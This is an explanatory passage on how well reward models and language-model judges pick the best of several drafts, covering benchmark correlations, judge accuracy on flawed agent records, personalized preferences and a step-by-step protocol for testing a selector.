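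### Evidence that judges can choose well

The September 2026 study is more encouraging. Two small language models wrote up to 40 answers to each of 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, and two model judges chose among them. The two writers, two subjects, two judges and four pool sizes made 32 settings, and the chosen answer scored higher than a single answer in all of them.

The average gain grew with the number of drafts about as fast as the normal model predicts. The average maximum of forty standard normal draws is 2.1 times that of four, so the 7.8-point gain from four drafts should grow to about 16 points with forty. The actual gain was 17.2 points. The results showed no sign of overoptimization at these pool sizes.

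The study used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rather than people to grade the chosen answers. It graded them against a detailed list of criteria for each question, and the judges had the same list when they made their choices. One of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same model family as the grader and may share some of its errors. The results show that a judge with explicit criteria can find answers that meet them. A judge without such a list may do much worse at finding the best story or the most useful advice.

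The same judges were less reliable with unfinished answers. In beam search, the judge repeatedly scores partial answers, and the model continues only the ones that score highest. With Llama 3.1 8B on the scientific questions, beam search scored between 40.5 and 54.8, compared with 55.1 for a single ordinary answer. It did better than a single answer in most other settings, so its value depends on the model and the subject.

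### Can a benchmark identify a good reward model?

A public benchmark can help a developer choose a reward model without running a full best-of-n experiment. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, built from 1,865 prompts. In most of its tests, a reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on earlier benchmarks such as RM-Bench, which use pairs of answers.

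The researchers then checked whether reward models with higher benchmark scores picked better drafts. An open 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 drafts for each prompt from seven other tests, in areas such as maths, programming and factual knowledge. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models picked the draft it scored highest. Across the reward models, average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the picks.

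This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from poor ones, but the correlation depends partly on how widely the models differ. If a developer has already narrowed the choice to models whose benchmark scores vary only a third as much, and the unexplained differences in selection results stay the same size, the correlation falls from 0.87 to about 0.5. The benchmark is therefore less useful for choosing among the top few candidates. It also does not show how much of the possible gain a given model would recover.

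A reward model's score on the relevant part of the benchmark can be more informative than its average score. Scores on the maths questions were especially good at predicting how well reward models pick drafts in maths and programming. Scores on the part that tests whether reward models treat equally valid answers alike were weaker predictors, which makes sense because arbitrarily preferring one right answer to another does not make the pick worse.

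The benchmark predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model, and those that scored from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good results. Reward models built on a different base model from the one being trained often did badly despite high benchmark scores.

### Choosing from a set of flawed drafts

The judges in *Time to REFLECT* did worse with several alternatives than with one, but they also struggled with single pairs. The researchers took records of AI agents' work and their final reports, and planted a specific fault in each, leaving the rest unchanged. Judges scored the original and the altered version separately, and passed only if they gave the original the higher score.

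The best judges passed only 45.7% of the tests on reasoning, 54.5% on the use of tools such as web search, and 47.5% on final reports. Qwen3-32B failed all 140 reasoning tests. A judge that gave random, untied scores would have passed about half, so Qwen3-32B probably gave both versions the same score nearly every time. Ties also kept the judge from choosing in Landesberg's experiment.

Scoring individual steps or passages raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Some faults, such as a report drifting away from the question, were still easier to spot when the judge read the whole work.

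When the original had to outscore all the altered versions at once, accuracy dropped more for the agents' records of their work than for their reports, which are shorter and easier to compare. This test is stricter than most real selection, because each altered version differs from the original in one place and picking any of them counts as a failure, whether the fault is minor or serious. The results therefore show how often judges miss the best draft, but not how much worse their picks are.

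### Predicting what individual users want

A selector that does well on average may choose poorly for a particular person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that included the things on the list and another that left those things out. The best reward model or judge chose the answer that suited the user at most 76% of the time in each of three subject areas.

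Even that figure may overstate how well the selectors identified personal preferences. In the main test, they did not receive the user's history or list, so they could rely only on what people generally like. Human annotators also rated the rejected answers lower for helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0). Some correct choices may therefore reflect general quality rather than personal preference.

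Giving the selectors the user's raw history made their choices worse. When a separate model first turned the history into a short list of likely preferences, the choices were as good as those made without the history, and often better. A personal selector may therefore work better with stated criteria than with old conversations.

Ma and colleagues also compared how six reward models ranked on benchmarks with how they ranked in best-of-16 selection. The rank correlation was only 0.09 for two earlier personalized benchmarks. It was 0.26 for their own benchmark, although measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking were more favourable. With only six models, a correlation of at least 0.26 would occur by chance about a third of the time. A language model, not the users themselves, graded the picks using each user's list. The study gives little reason to rely on any of these benchmarks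 for choosing a personal selector, but it has too few models to show that they don't work.

### Testing a selector before relying on it

No benchmark can replace a test on the drafts a selector will actually face. A basic test has five steps:

1. Collect prompts from real use and draw a pool for each, with the same model, settings and number of drafts as in the finished system.
2. Have people, or another trusted measure, give every draft a gold score without seeing the selector's scores.
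3. Run the selector and compare its picks with random choice and perfect selection.
4. Report recovery, top-1 accuracy, within-prompt correlation and the share of pools with a tie for the top score.
5. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the prompts to estimate the margin of error.

The gold measure should not share the selector's likely errors. If the selector is a model judge with a list of criteria, a related model using the same list will probably overrate its picks. If people supply the gold scores, having two of them rate some of the same drafts shows how noisy the scores are.

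The number of prompts matters more than one might expect. Landesberg estimated GPT-5's recovery again with reference scores for only some of the prompts.

| Prompts with reference scores | Estimated recovery | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| about 1,290 | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
| about 490 | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, it would be about 13 percentage points in either direction, too wide to distinguish a recovery of 15% from one of 25%.

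A quicker test shows only whether the selector helps. For each prompt, a reader compares the selector's pick with a random other draft from the same pool, without knowing which is which. This takes one comparison per prompt instead of a score for every draft. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Annotators in *HREF* took three minutes per comparison, and at that rate the work would take 20 hours.

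In the normal model with pools of four, a selector with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would win about 60% of these comparisons if readers always recognized the better draft. Readers' mistakes would bring the figure closer to 50%. The test cannot measure recovery, because nobody looks for the best draft in each pool. But if the picks don't clearly beat random drafts, the developer can stop paying for extra drafts or try another selector.
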